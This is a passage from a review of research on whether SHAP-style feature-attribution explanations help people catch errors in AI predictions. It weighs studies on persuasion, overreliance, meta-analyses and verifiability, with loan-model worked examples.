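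In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same thing with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan a day's meals for their "mother", who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all foods. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". A third saw real ones, which described the calorie calculation and gave the system's certainty.

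| Of the 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations raised trust almost as much as the real ones, and slightly more people felt they understood the system after reading the empty ones. But the groups were tiny, and everyone in them had a background in IT. If the explanations had no effect on people's choices, a split of four to none between two groups of ten would still happen about 9% of the time. Choosing the salad was also not clearly a mistake, since the mother was willing to eat it if the alternatives would affect her weight loss too much.

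The supposedly empty text also promised users the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have responded to this promise rather than to the mere presence of a reason.

Other experiments suggest that people do notice the content of explanations. In Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, participants watched a system classify images and estimated its accuracy. They significantly underestimated its accuracy when the explanations made little sense to a human. If merely having an explanation were enough to persuade people, bad explanations would not have lowered their estimates. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs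 had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but "bogus" explanations, which did not reflect how it worked, than when it gave none. In the earlier hotel-review experiment, randomly placed highlights increased agreement with the model, but real highlights increased it more.

The content of an explanation therefore probably has some effect, contrary to the strict version of the mechanism. A weaker version fits the evidence better, in which people look at the explanation and judge whether it seems reasonable. They can still miss errors, because a wrong prediction can have a reasonable-looking explanation.

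Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested this with 136 online participants. Each read short passages with a question and an AI's answer, and judged whether the answer was right. Everyone saw four right and four wrong answers without knowing this ratio. Two groups saw no explanation, and the others saw either highlighted words or a short text. Some highlights came from feature-attribution methods for neural networks and others from people.

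Across all groups, participants accepted 515 of 544 right answers (95%) and 261 of 544 wrong ones (48%). Of their 290 mistakes, 261 came from accepting a wrong answer, so their scores are a fairly good measure of how well they caught errors.

People who found the explanations more helpful tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.26), as did people who trusted the AI more (−0.38). Participants gave the lowest helpfulness ratings to highlights from integrated gradients, a feature-attribution method. Those who saw these highlights judged 81% of answers correctly, compared with 72% for those who saw the better-liked highlights made by people and 79% for those who saw none. Pafla and colleagues speculate that the unhelpful highlights made people read the passage more carefully.

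These results are weaker than they look. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, and most groups had only about 15 people. The correlations also depend on the AI being wrong half the time. Someone who accepted every answer would score 50% here but 90% with an AI that was right 90% of the time, so trust might well correlate with better scores with that AI. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since someone who misses an error believes the answer is right and so has good reason to call its explanation helpful.

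The paper does offer a believable account of how an explanation's content could persuade. It suggests that people like an explanation when it highlights the words they would have highlighted themselves. The researchers admit to doing this while preparing the study, and call it explanation confirmation bias. A loan officer who already suspects that an applicant will default would take a long bar for missed payments as confirmation, even if the applicant would have repaid.

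### Irrelevant detail about a discriminatory model

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) provides the most striking evidence for the persuasion view. "Trust junk" is material that makes a model look trustworthy without helping anyone judge it. The researchers built a model to predict who would pass the bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was still 93.7% accurate because most candidates passed, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate.

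Eighty-three online participants each reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each candidate would pass the exam. Every participant saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model. One group saw only this information. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics, graphs comparing the candidate with others, and short profiles of similar candidates with their real exam results. All the added information was correct, but none of it showed how the model made its predictions.

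The group with the most information followed the model on 89.3% of its errors, compared with 75.3% in the other two groups. It also followed the model more often overall (82.6% against 69.5%) and had a trust rating of 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group with the least information. Only 12 of the 28 people in the group with the least information noticed a problem with race or gender, though this was the highest share of any group. Nobody worked out exactly what the model was doing.

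The overreliance figures probably rest on very few errors. On average, participants agreed with the model 73.9% of the time and were right 66.6% of the time. Averaged over all the participants, the reported overreliance is about 80%. If $e$ is the share of the eight predictions that were wrong, then

$$0.739-0.666=e\,(2\times0.80-1)$$

which gives an $e$ of about 0.12, or one wrong prediction in eight. A rate of 89.3% would then mean that 25 of 28 people followed the model on a single wrong prediction. The result for overall agreement is sturdier because it uses all eight.

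Correll and colleagues left out feature importance scores because these would have revealed that the model relied on race and gender, so their experiment did not test SHAP.

A made-up calculation shows how clearly a SHAP chart would have revealed this. Suppose that 6% of candidates are Black, half are men, and the two are unrelated. Let the output be 1 for a predicted fail and 0 for a predicted pass, so the baseline is 0.03. For a Black man, learning his race first raises the expected output from 0.03 to 0.50, and learning his gender then raises it to 1. In the other order, gender raises it from 0.03 to 0.06 and race raises it to 1. Averaging the two orders gives

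$$\phi_{\text{race}}=\tfrac{1}{2}(0.47+0.94)=0.705\qquad\phi_{\text{gender}}=\tfrac{1}{2}(0.50+0.03)=0.265$$

Test scores, grades and every other input except race and gender get a SHAP value of zero, because changing them never changes the prediction. Some versions of SHAP do assign small values to unused inputs that correlate with used ones. The chart would have two bars, labelled race and gender, and most people could see the problem without training.

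The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant detail persuades people, but it is not evidence against a chart of what the model actually used. The result still matters for SHAP because the chart rarely appears alone. The fraud-review interface described earlier also shows a percentile and a plot of scores across the dataset. Material like this could make a prediction more convincing even if the chart itself did not.

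### What advice does without an explanation

People may also become more confident because an AI has given them an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a series of experiments without feature attribution. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could ask a language model, which gave a short reply. The researchers chose questions the model almost always got wrong.

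One experiment with 812 participants measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. People without the AI declined to answer more often (17% of questions compared with 1%), which could have lowered their average confidence. But even if they had rated their confidence at zero on every declined question, their average on the rest would have been only about 36.

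It helped a little to give participants 10 cents for each right answer and take away 10 cents for each wrong one. Under those terms, participants with the AI asked it less often and got 17% right, but their confidence was still 73.5. In a later experiment with 853 participants, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a risk score does on a fraud analyst's screen. When no money was at stake, the automatic answers cut the share of questions people declined from 35% to 1%, and the share they got right from 27% to 7%.

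The size of these effects may not carry over to a loan or fraud model. Such models are usually right, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test advice that was usually right. A sentence from a chatbot may also be more convincing than a number. But the experiment shows that advice alone can make people much more confident and much less accurate. A study of whether SHAP charts raise confidence therefore needs a prediction-only condition.

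Explanations can make people more likely to follow a wrong prediction, but in both the bar-exam experiment and the question-answering study, most of this overreliance occurred without them. In the bar-exam experiment, people with little information about the model already followed it on about three-quarters of its errors, and providing all the extra material raised that share by 14 percentage points. In the question-answering study, the groups without explanations did about as well as the best groups with them.

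## The case that explanations add little to the prediction itself

Explanations may also do very little. Users already see the model's prediction, and a SHAP chart mostly refers to inputs that are also on the screen. The chart will barely change their decisions in either direction if they weigh the prediction and skim everything else.

If explanations add little, people who see them should accept about as many predictions, and feel about as sure of their answers, as people who see the prediction alone, whereas the persuasion view implies that they should accept more predictions, right and wrong alike, and feel surer. The experiment with photographed meals gave an early hint that explanations add little, since most of the gain in accuracy came from the recommendation alone.

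### The average effect

The best available estimate of the average effect comes from Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. Participants chose among set answers, such as whether a review was genuine, and different groups got different kinds of help. Haag left out studies in which the same people tried several kinds of help, because they could carry over what they had learned.

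The tasks varied in difficulty, so Haag converted each result into a standardised mean difference. This divides the gap between two groups by how much individual participants vary:

$$g=\frac{\text{mean accuracy with explanation}-\text{mean accuracy without it}}{\text{standard deviation of participants' accuracy}}$$

Suppose people who see only predictions get 75% right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of them score between 65% and 85%. A standardised difference of 0.09 then means explanations raise the average to 75.9%. A randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore one without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations did nothing.

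| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval | Percentage points in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained predictions against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 5.2 |
| Explained predictions against predictions alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.9 |
| The same, feature attributions only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 1.1 |
| The same, studies at low risk of bias only | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.5 |
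| The same, studies at high risk of bias only | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 2.8 |

The first row covers 4,589 participants and the second 7,706. The rows draw on partly different studies, so the difference between them is only approximate, but most of the benefit of an explained prediction evidently comes from the prediction itself.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Common problems included not describing how participants were assigned to groups and dropping some of them afterwards. The four studies at high risk reported the largest benefits. Without them, the average falls to 0.07 and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) includes zero. The 17 studies at low risk average 0.05, or half a percentage point in the example.

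Feature attributions did slightly better (0.11) than the other two types of explanation, which showed similar cases (0.07) or what change to the inputs would flip the prediction (−0.02). These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). The feature-attribution studies also used a mix of methods, so 0.11 is not an estimate for SHAP in particular.

Some of the groups without explanations also saw the model's confidence score. If such scores help people, the comparison understates what an explanation adds to the prediction alone. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, instead counted confidence scores as a kind of explanation. They still found nearly the same average, 0.07, from 11 comparisons with 999 observations. The two averages are similar partly because Haag's analysis includes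 many of the same experiments.

With so little data, their 95% interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30. Their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from −0.59 to 0.74. In the example, that is a range from a loss of six points to a gain of seven. Haag's larger dataset shows less variation. Removing five unusual estimates cut the share of variation that sampling error cannot explain from 50% to 15%, but barely changed the average. A small benefit therefore seems typical, with quite different results in a few settings.

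The upper end of Haag's interval is 0.16, or 1.6 points in the example, which is strong evidence that explanations do not usually make people much more accurate on tasks like these. But a particular bank's loan officers might be an exception, so the bank cannot conclude from this result whether SHAP charts would help them.

### How much the user's own skill matters

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI's help did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (−0.23), but better than people alone (0.64). Whether an experiment included explanations made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence than Haag's, because the experiments with and without explanations differed in many other ways.

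The relative skill of the people and the AI did matter. Vaccaro and colleagues describe earlier research in which an AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. People's accuracy rose from 55% alone to 69% with the AI's predictions on the reviews, and from 81% to 90% on the birds.

To reach 90% on the birds, people must have correctly answered at least 63% of the cases that the AI got wrong (17 of every 27). They saw only the prediction and sometimes a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of case, without explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at deciding when to trust it. If so, knowledge of the task can do much of what explanations are supposed to do, and explanations will look unimportant in any experiment where participants lack that knowledge.

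### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Average accuracy is indirect evidence of whether people catch errors. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues tested directly whether explanations helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. They recruited 300 crowd workers to read 50 short profiles each. Half judged whether the person had a high income, a task on which the model was right about 84% of the time. The other half judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, a task on which the model was right about 69% of the time. For each task, one group worked alone, one saw the model's prediction, and one saw the prediction with an explanation.

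The explanation was a short rule listing the conditions that were enough to determine the prediction, whatever the other inputs were. Like a SHAP chart, it showed which inputs mattered, but it gave no numbers for their contributions.

On the income task, people did better when they saw the model's predictions than when they worked alone, and adding explanations made no significant further difference. On the reoffending task, neither predictions alone nor predictions with explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to spot errors, but explanations did not improve that ability or make people follow the model more often overall. Seeing a prediction made people slightly more confident, and adding an explanation did not increase their confidence further.

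These results fit better with the view that explanations add little to the prediction than with the view that they persuade people. People also took about as long to answer with the explanation as without it, which suggests that many gave it little attention. Alufaisan and colleagues offer another possibility, that extra information does not necessarily improve decisions even when it is relevant.

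One experiment of this size could still miss a small effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference $g$ between two groups, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{g^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{g^2}$$

people. For a difference of 0.09, that is about 1,900 people per group. Alufaisan and colleagues had 100 people with explanations and 100 with predictions alone, enough to detect a difference of about 0.40. Participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 points, so explanations could have raised or lowered it by three or four points without the experiment reliably showing it.

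*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested the same people in three steps. They answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's prediction and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose over the three steps. The researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so following it more often would probably have helped them, but the explanations did not lead to that improvement. The sample was small (the reported statistics imply about 27 people). Because nobody answered a third time without an explanation, the rise in confidence could have come from thinking about the question for longer.

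### Explanations combined with feedback

Explanations might help more if people could learn what the model's reasons look like when it is wrong, but to learn this they need to find out whether each answer was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only ten included groups that got this kind of feedback.

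The combination of person and AI did better than either alone, by an estimated 0.30, when people had both explanations and feedback, but worse, by 0.31, when they had explanations without feedback. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations improve joint performance mainly when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

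The evidence for this is thin. The interval around the 0.30 estimate, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. The estimate also uses the better of the person and the AI as its baseline, so it does not measure what explanations add to a prediction when people get feedback in both cases.

The studies with both explanations and feedback came from four papers, including the one by Alufaisan and colleagues and the earlier one with beer and book reviews. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the model's output alone in either of these two, even with feedback after every case. The beer and book experiments also used cases on which the AI was no better than people, which makes it easier for people and the AI together to outperform either alone.

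Berger and colleagues checked whether other differences between the studies, such as the relative skill of people and AI, could explain the pattern. Adding these to the analysis one at a time did not change the direction of the result. But they acknowledge that none of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, which a causal claim would need. Feedback is also slower in many jobs than in an experiment, and a loan officer may wait years to learn whether an applicant repaid.

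### What average accuracy can hide

A tiny change in accuracy can come with a large change in behaviour. If a model is right 80% of the time, very different effects on behaviour produce the 0.9-point gain from Haag's average under the earlier accuracy formula.

| What the explanation does | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people catch errors | no change | −4.5 points | +0.9 points |
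| Persuades people | +5 points | +15.5 points | +0.9 points |
| Changes little | +0.9 points | −0.9 points | +0.9 points |

The average therefore cannot show which of the three views is right. In the persuasion row, overreliance rises by more than 15 points, yet a meta-analysis of accuracy would show a small benefit, as in the earlier 100-case example.

A recent experiment by several of the researchers from the 2021 study had a similar result. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 online participants to judge people's incomes or whether students would pass a course. A language model made the predictions and, for some groups, wrote explanations that ranged from neutral to extremely persuasive. None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy, but people followed the model significantly more often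 with neutral explanations than with predictions alone.

Marusich and colleagues analyzed right and wrong predictions separately and found that with explanations, people's acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as their acceptance of right ones. People could tell the two apart fairly well when they saw only the predictions, but less well when they also saw explanations. This analysis was exploratory, and the written explanations may have been more persuasive than bar charts would be. Still, someone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

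Most experiments contain too few wrong predictions to reveal such changes. Suppose two groups of 50 people each judge 20 cases, four of them with wrong predictions. Each group makes 1,000 judgments, but only 200 of these are about wrong predictions. If overreliance is around 60%, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.6\times0.4}{200}}\approx0.10$$

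or about 10 percentage points. The true margin is wider, because some people accept nearly everything and others are more sceptical. An explanation could raise overreliance from 60% to 68% and the researchers would probably report no significant effect.

The 2021 experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues is more informative on this point than most. Participants each judged 50 cases with the help of fairly inaccurate models, so the experiment collected almost 1,200 judgments of wrong predictions with explanations and about as many without. A large change in overreliance would probably have shown up in that many judgments. For the type of explanation tested, the small effect on accuracy therefore does not seem to hide a large effect on error-catching.

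Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that weight each kind of error by the harm it is expected to cause. Haag's analysis could not do this, because it needed one measure that all the studies shared. It also did not cover confidence, so it cannot show whether explanations make people more confident in wrong answers.

### Whether long experiments cause overreliance

Participants in these experiments often judge 20 to 50 similar cases in a row. They may get tired, stop reading and accept whatever the model predicts. If so, an explanation that helps an attentive user could have almost no effect on the average participant.

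Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested this with 47 people, who read 50 short biographies and chose each subject's occupation from five options. All of them saw a model's prediction, and some also saw words highlighted by LIME. Each block of five biographies had exactly one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track overreliance throughout the study.

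Among people who did all 50 tasks in one sitting, the fitted trend in overreliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. They also spent less time on each task as they went on. This is consistent with fatigue or boredom, but they may also have come to trust the model more as they got used to it.

To separate these possibilities, Zhang and colleagues had other participants take breaks of at least an hour between blocks. The breaks did not clearly reduce overreliance. Among participants who took them, overreliance fell slightly over the series for those without explanations but rose for those with them, the opposite of what the researchers had hoped. With about a dozen people in each condition, this could be noise. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may not have made the work less tiresome, and Zhang and colleagues leave the question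 open.

If working through a long series of cases causes overreliance, results from crowd workers may not apply to a doctor who consults a model once or twice a day. They may apply better to a fraud analyst, who also works through a long queue of similar cases.

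## Whether a chart of feature contributions can reveal a wrong prediction

Even an attentive user can catch an error from a chart only if the chart contains some sign of it. SHAP values explain the model's output whether or not it is correct, so a chart can describe the model accurately and still accompany a wrong prediction.

The loan applicant in the earlier example had a predicted risk of 0.65. Suppose the bank treats this as a prediction of default, but the applicant would have repaid. Whether the loan officer can detect the error from the chart depends on what caused it.

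### Four ways for the loan model to be wrong

| Why the prediction was wrong | What the chart shows | What the loan officer must know to object |
|---|---|---|
| The records contain another person's missed payments | A long bar for missed payments | That this applicant paid on time |
| The model relies on the application number, which happened to correlate with default in old data | A bar for the application number | That application numbers have no bearing on repayment |
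| The applicant is about to start a better-paid job, and the model has no input for this | A bar for the current income | That the applicant has a new job and the model ignores it |
| The risk really was 0.65, and the applicant was one of the 35 in 100 who repay | The bars for income and missed payments | Nothing that anyone could know in advance |

Despite the mix-up in the records, the chart looks exactly as it would for someone who really had missed those payments. As with the mistyped income earlier, it can only show the officer which entry to check against another source. When missed payments are unknown, the same model estimates the risk at 0.25, so this one entry decides the outcome.

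A bar for the application number looks wrong in itself, as the patient ID did in the earlier medical example. But an interface that shows only the four largest contributions, like the fraud-review one, would leave the bar out if it weren't among them.

The new job doesn't appear in the chart. A list of the model's inputs might remind the officer that the model has no field for job offers, but the bank could provide that list without calculating any SHAP values.

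A chart of feature contributions also can't show when a prediction will be wrong by chance, and checking more carefully wouldn't help. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 10% risk of default for each of 100 loan applicants and predicts that all of them will repay. About ten will default. If a loan officer overrides the model for 20 applicants, with no information beyond the model's inputs, they will catch about two defaults and turn away about 18 people who would have repaid. Yet the usual measure of overreliance counts it as the officer's failure whenever they accept a prediction of repayment and the applicant defaults.

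*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, describes two loan applicants whose recorded details are identical. The AI gives the same advice about both, but one repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, relying on the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. The paper proposes judging the user's strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate whenever the AI is more likely than the user to be right, given what the user could know at the time. Experiments on loans or reoffending probably include many errors that users couldn't detect from the recorded details, so no explanation could eliminate overreliance without also leading users to reject correct advice in many cases.

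### Checking the answer instead of the reasons

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. They compare this to mathematical puzzles that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, it can take a very long search to colour a map-like network with three colours so that no two neighbours match, but a finished colouring can be checked by looking once at each pair of neighbours. Similarly, the highlighted path through a maze in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues is quicker to check than to find.

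A feature attribution describes how the model reached its answer, which usually doesn't show whether the answer is right. Whether it does depends more on the task than on the format of the explanation. In one example, an AI answers a question about Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that names the city. A user can check the answer from that sentence alone. In another, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects and the theme. The review goes on to say that the film was terrible, so a user has to read all of it to find the error.

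The film review is an example of what Fok and Weld call "plausible but wrong", where the model makes a bad decision for a believable reason. They think such cases are common and that explanations therefore rarely make an error obvious. They allow for exceptions, such as a lung-cancer model that highlights a mark outside the lung.

Even then, an absurd reason does not prove that the prediction is wrong. An applicant whom the model predicts will default may still do so, even if the longest bar on the chart is for the application number. An officer who rejects the prediction because of that bar may replace a correct prediction with a wrong one. At best, the officer learns to ignore this prediction and has to judge the application from scratch.

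To support the argument, the paper lists 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The other 24 include all the feature-importance explanations. In 21 of these, people working with the AI did not do better than both, and in the remaining three they did so even without the explanations.

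This pattern is not conclusive. Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were published, and deciding which explanations are verifiable is partly a matter of judgment. Requiring a person using the AI to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone is also a demanding standard, and an explanation could help users catch some errors without meeting it. But the argument explains why the maze experiments found a clear benefit when many others did not.

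### Easy and hard decisions

If users need to know something about the answer to check it, feature attributions should help most with decisions that users could nearly make alone. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, tested this with 200 online participants, who read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. Ninety-seven participants saw a model's prediction and the words that counted most for and against it, according to LIME. The other 103 saw only the prediction. Each participant judged 19 biographies with the model's help, and the model was wrong on five.

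The researchers chose errors that most people would not have made on their own, so that anyone who accepted a wrong prediction had probably done so because of the model. They measured difficulty by how much participants disagreed when they had no AI. If a share $a$ of people chose the most popular of the five answers, the difficulty was

$$d=1-\frac{a-0.2}{0.8}$$

This is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly. The biographies with wrong predictions ranged from 0.10 to 0.66.

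On easy biographies, people with highlights accepted fewer wrong predictions than people without them. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose (p = 0.039 for the change). In the fitted model, it disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5, where roughly 60% of unaided people choose the same answer. On the hardest biographies, the group with highlights accepted slightly more wrong predictions, but it is unclear from the study whether this effect was real.

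The evidence is only suggestive. The same change with difficulty was not significant when the researchers measured correct answers instead of agreement (p = 0.118). When they split the biographies into easy, medium and hard groups, the amount by which the AI increased agreement with its errors did not differ significantly between the conditions in any group. Even on easy biographies, people with highlights chose the model's wrong answer more often than people without any AI did, so the explanation seems to have undone only part of the harm from the wrong prediction.

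The maze experiments seem to contradict this, because explanations reduced overreliance in the harder mazes, but the two kinds of difficulty differ. A hard maze takes more effort but has one clear solution that anyone can find with enough time, whereas a hard biography fits more than one profession however long someone studies it. Loan decisions are more like the biographies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that feature-based explanations could be useful for supervising large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation, though banks and hospitals are more likely to want help with hard decisions.

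### What leads people to override a model

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while working with an AI. Half judged whether people earned more than $50,000, and half matched biographies to professions. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and later judged them again with the AI, which was wrong on six. For eight cases they saw a LIME explanation, and for the other eight, two similar cases with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each. Most participants had experience with machine learning, so the study is better evidence about how people reason than about how well non-experts do.

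Participants overrode the AI for three reasons. Some had a strong view of the answer. One ignored the prediction because they knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot. Others disagreed with the weight the explanation gave to some feature. Others noticed a sign that the prediction was unreliable, such as a similar case that the AI had got wrong.

In the loan example, an officer could overrule the model because of the new job only through the first route, which does not require a chart. The bar for the application number would work through the second route, which feature attribution is meant to support. LIME did not support it well. The table adds up the counts for the two tasks.

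| Situation | With LIME | With two similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, person right at first: kept the right answer | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| AI wrong, person wrong at first: changed to the right answer | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |
| AI right, person right at first: changed to a wrong answer | 6 of 95 | 0 of 88 |

The middle row includes the cases in which an explanation could do the most good, because the person and the AI have made the same mistake. The income task had only two possible answers, so whenever a participant and the AI were both wrong, they had made the same mistake. Participants corrected it one time in 25 when shown LIME charts and six times in 21 when shown similar cases.

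Participants also sometimes accepted a wrong prediction after seeing a bad reason for it. In the biography task, participants with LIME gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one ten times. In four of these cases, they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the AI anyway. Participants also rejected a few right predictions (bottom row), mainly because they objected to a detail in the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature.

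The study had no prediction-only condition, so it cannot show whether LIME was better or worse than giving people the prediction alone. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is fairer because every participant used both, in random order, but the counts are small.

The LIME explanations did contain one useful clue, which was how nearly the evidence for and against an answer cancelled out. Chen and colleagues marked an explanation as balanced if the gap between its positive and negative weights was among the smallest quarter. By their counts, 41 of the 78 wrong predictions that participants saw with LIME had a balanced explanation, compared with 23 of the 130 right ones. Attributions can therefore give some information about which predictions are likely to be wrong, though they cannot show that a particular one is. Participants rarely commented on this clue, and it is mostly a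 sign of low confidence, which a single number could convey more directly.

### Irrelevant cues that nobody has mentioned

Charts seem best suited to revealing that a model relies on an irrelevant feature. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted such errors in image models. They trained one model on photographs in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The model then classified backgrounds with no animal in them as "bird" or "dog" with 97% accuracy, which showed that it had learned to rely on the background. Attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, gave weight to the background.

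The researchers trained another model on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong. This time the attributions were little help, because the highlighted regions for a mislabelled photograph looked much the same whether the model had learned from the right label or the wrong one. A model that has learned the wrong label for a dog can still base its prediction on the part of the image that shows the dog.

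Fifty-four people acted as testers deciding whether a dog-breed model was fit to sell, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They saw the photographs, the predictions and one of three types of attribution, none of them SHAP. For the three types in turn, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most people said that this model's highlights were not where they expected, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. Everyone saw attributions, so the study could not measure what effect they had beyond that of the predictions.

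The follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), did include a prediction-only condition. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated models on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned only some of them that a model might rely on irrelevant cues.

| Median rating | Sound model | Model that relies on an irrelevant cue |
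|---|---|---|
| No warning, predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| No warning, predictions and attributions | 4 | 3 |
| Warning, predictions only | 3 | 4 |
| Warning, predictions and attributions | 4 | 3 |

The paper concludes that none of the explanations it tested were effective for people without a warning, because these people never clearly rejected the faulty model. The ratings are slightly more favourable to attributions, which lowered these people's rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change, without changing their rating of the sound one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant became unsure about the faulty model rather than opposed to it. The faulty model's median rating was 2 only among people who had a warning and used another kind of explanation, which scores concepts that a person has named in advance.

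Researchers tested attribution methods by adding a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of the youngest age group, so that a model learned to use the tag to estimate age. Attributions for an X-ray without the tag gave little sign that the model relied on it, so a user had to know which images to look at. The methods also often highlighted the tag when the model ignored it.

A reply from the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), offers a way to compare how well explainers detect cues that nobody specified in advance. According to its subtitle, some of them may be effective. The comparison concerns the information in the explanation, which a user would still have to notice.

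A loan model should be easier to check than an X-ray model. Its inputs have names, and a column such as "application number" has a value for every applicant, so a loan officer does not need to find the right example or interpret a coloured patch. But SHAP charts can raise false alarms with tables too, because some versions of SHAP assign contributions to features the model never uses.

### Why two SHAP charts of one prediction can disagree

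Versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in unknown features. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) compare several in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. The conditional version averages the model's output over people who share the applicant's known features. The random-baseline version fills in the unknown features with values from people drawn at random, even if the resulting combination makes no sense. The baseline version takes the values from one fixed reference case.

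In an invented example, a model uses only missed payments to predict risk, giving 0.60 to applicants who have missed payments and 0.10 to those who have not. Twenty percent of all applicants have missed payments, but 50% of those in one postcode have. An applicant from that postcode has missed payments, so the predicted risk is 0.60.

| Version of SHAP | Starting point | Missed payments | Postcode |
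|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.20 | 0.325 | 0.075 |
| Random baseline | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Baseline (reference case with no missed payments) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |

The conditional version gives the postcode a bar because learning the postcode raises the expected risk from 0.20 to 0.35, even though the model does not use it. The arithmetic in all three rows is correct. The conditional version measures how much knowing the postcode changes the prediction one should expect, while the other two measure how the prediction would change if the postcode itself were different.

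A loan officer is likely to read the bar in the second way. They might then reject the prediction, or report the model for discriminating by neighbourhood, because of a feature it does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi found that the conditional version gave credit to all ten inputs of a simple model of how diabetes progresses, although the model used only three. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a case in which an unused feature gets as much credit as a used one that it correlates with.

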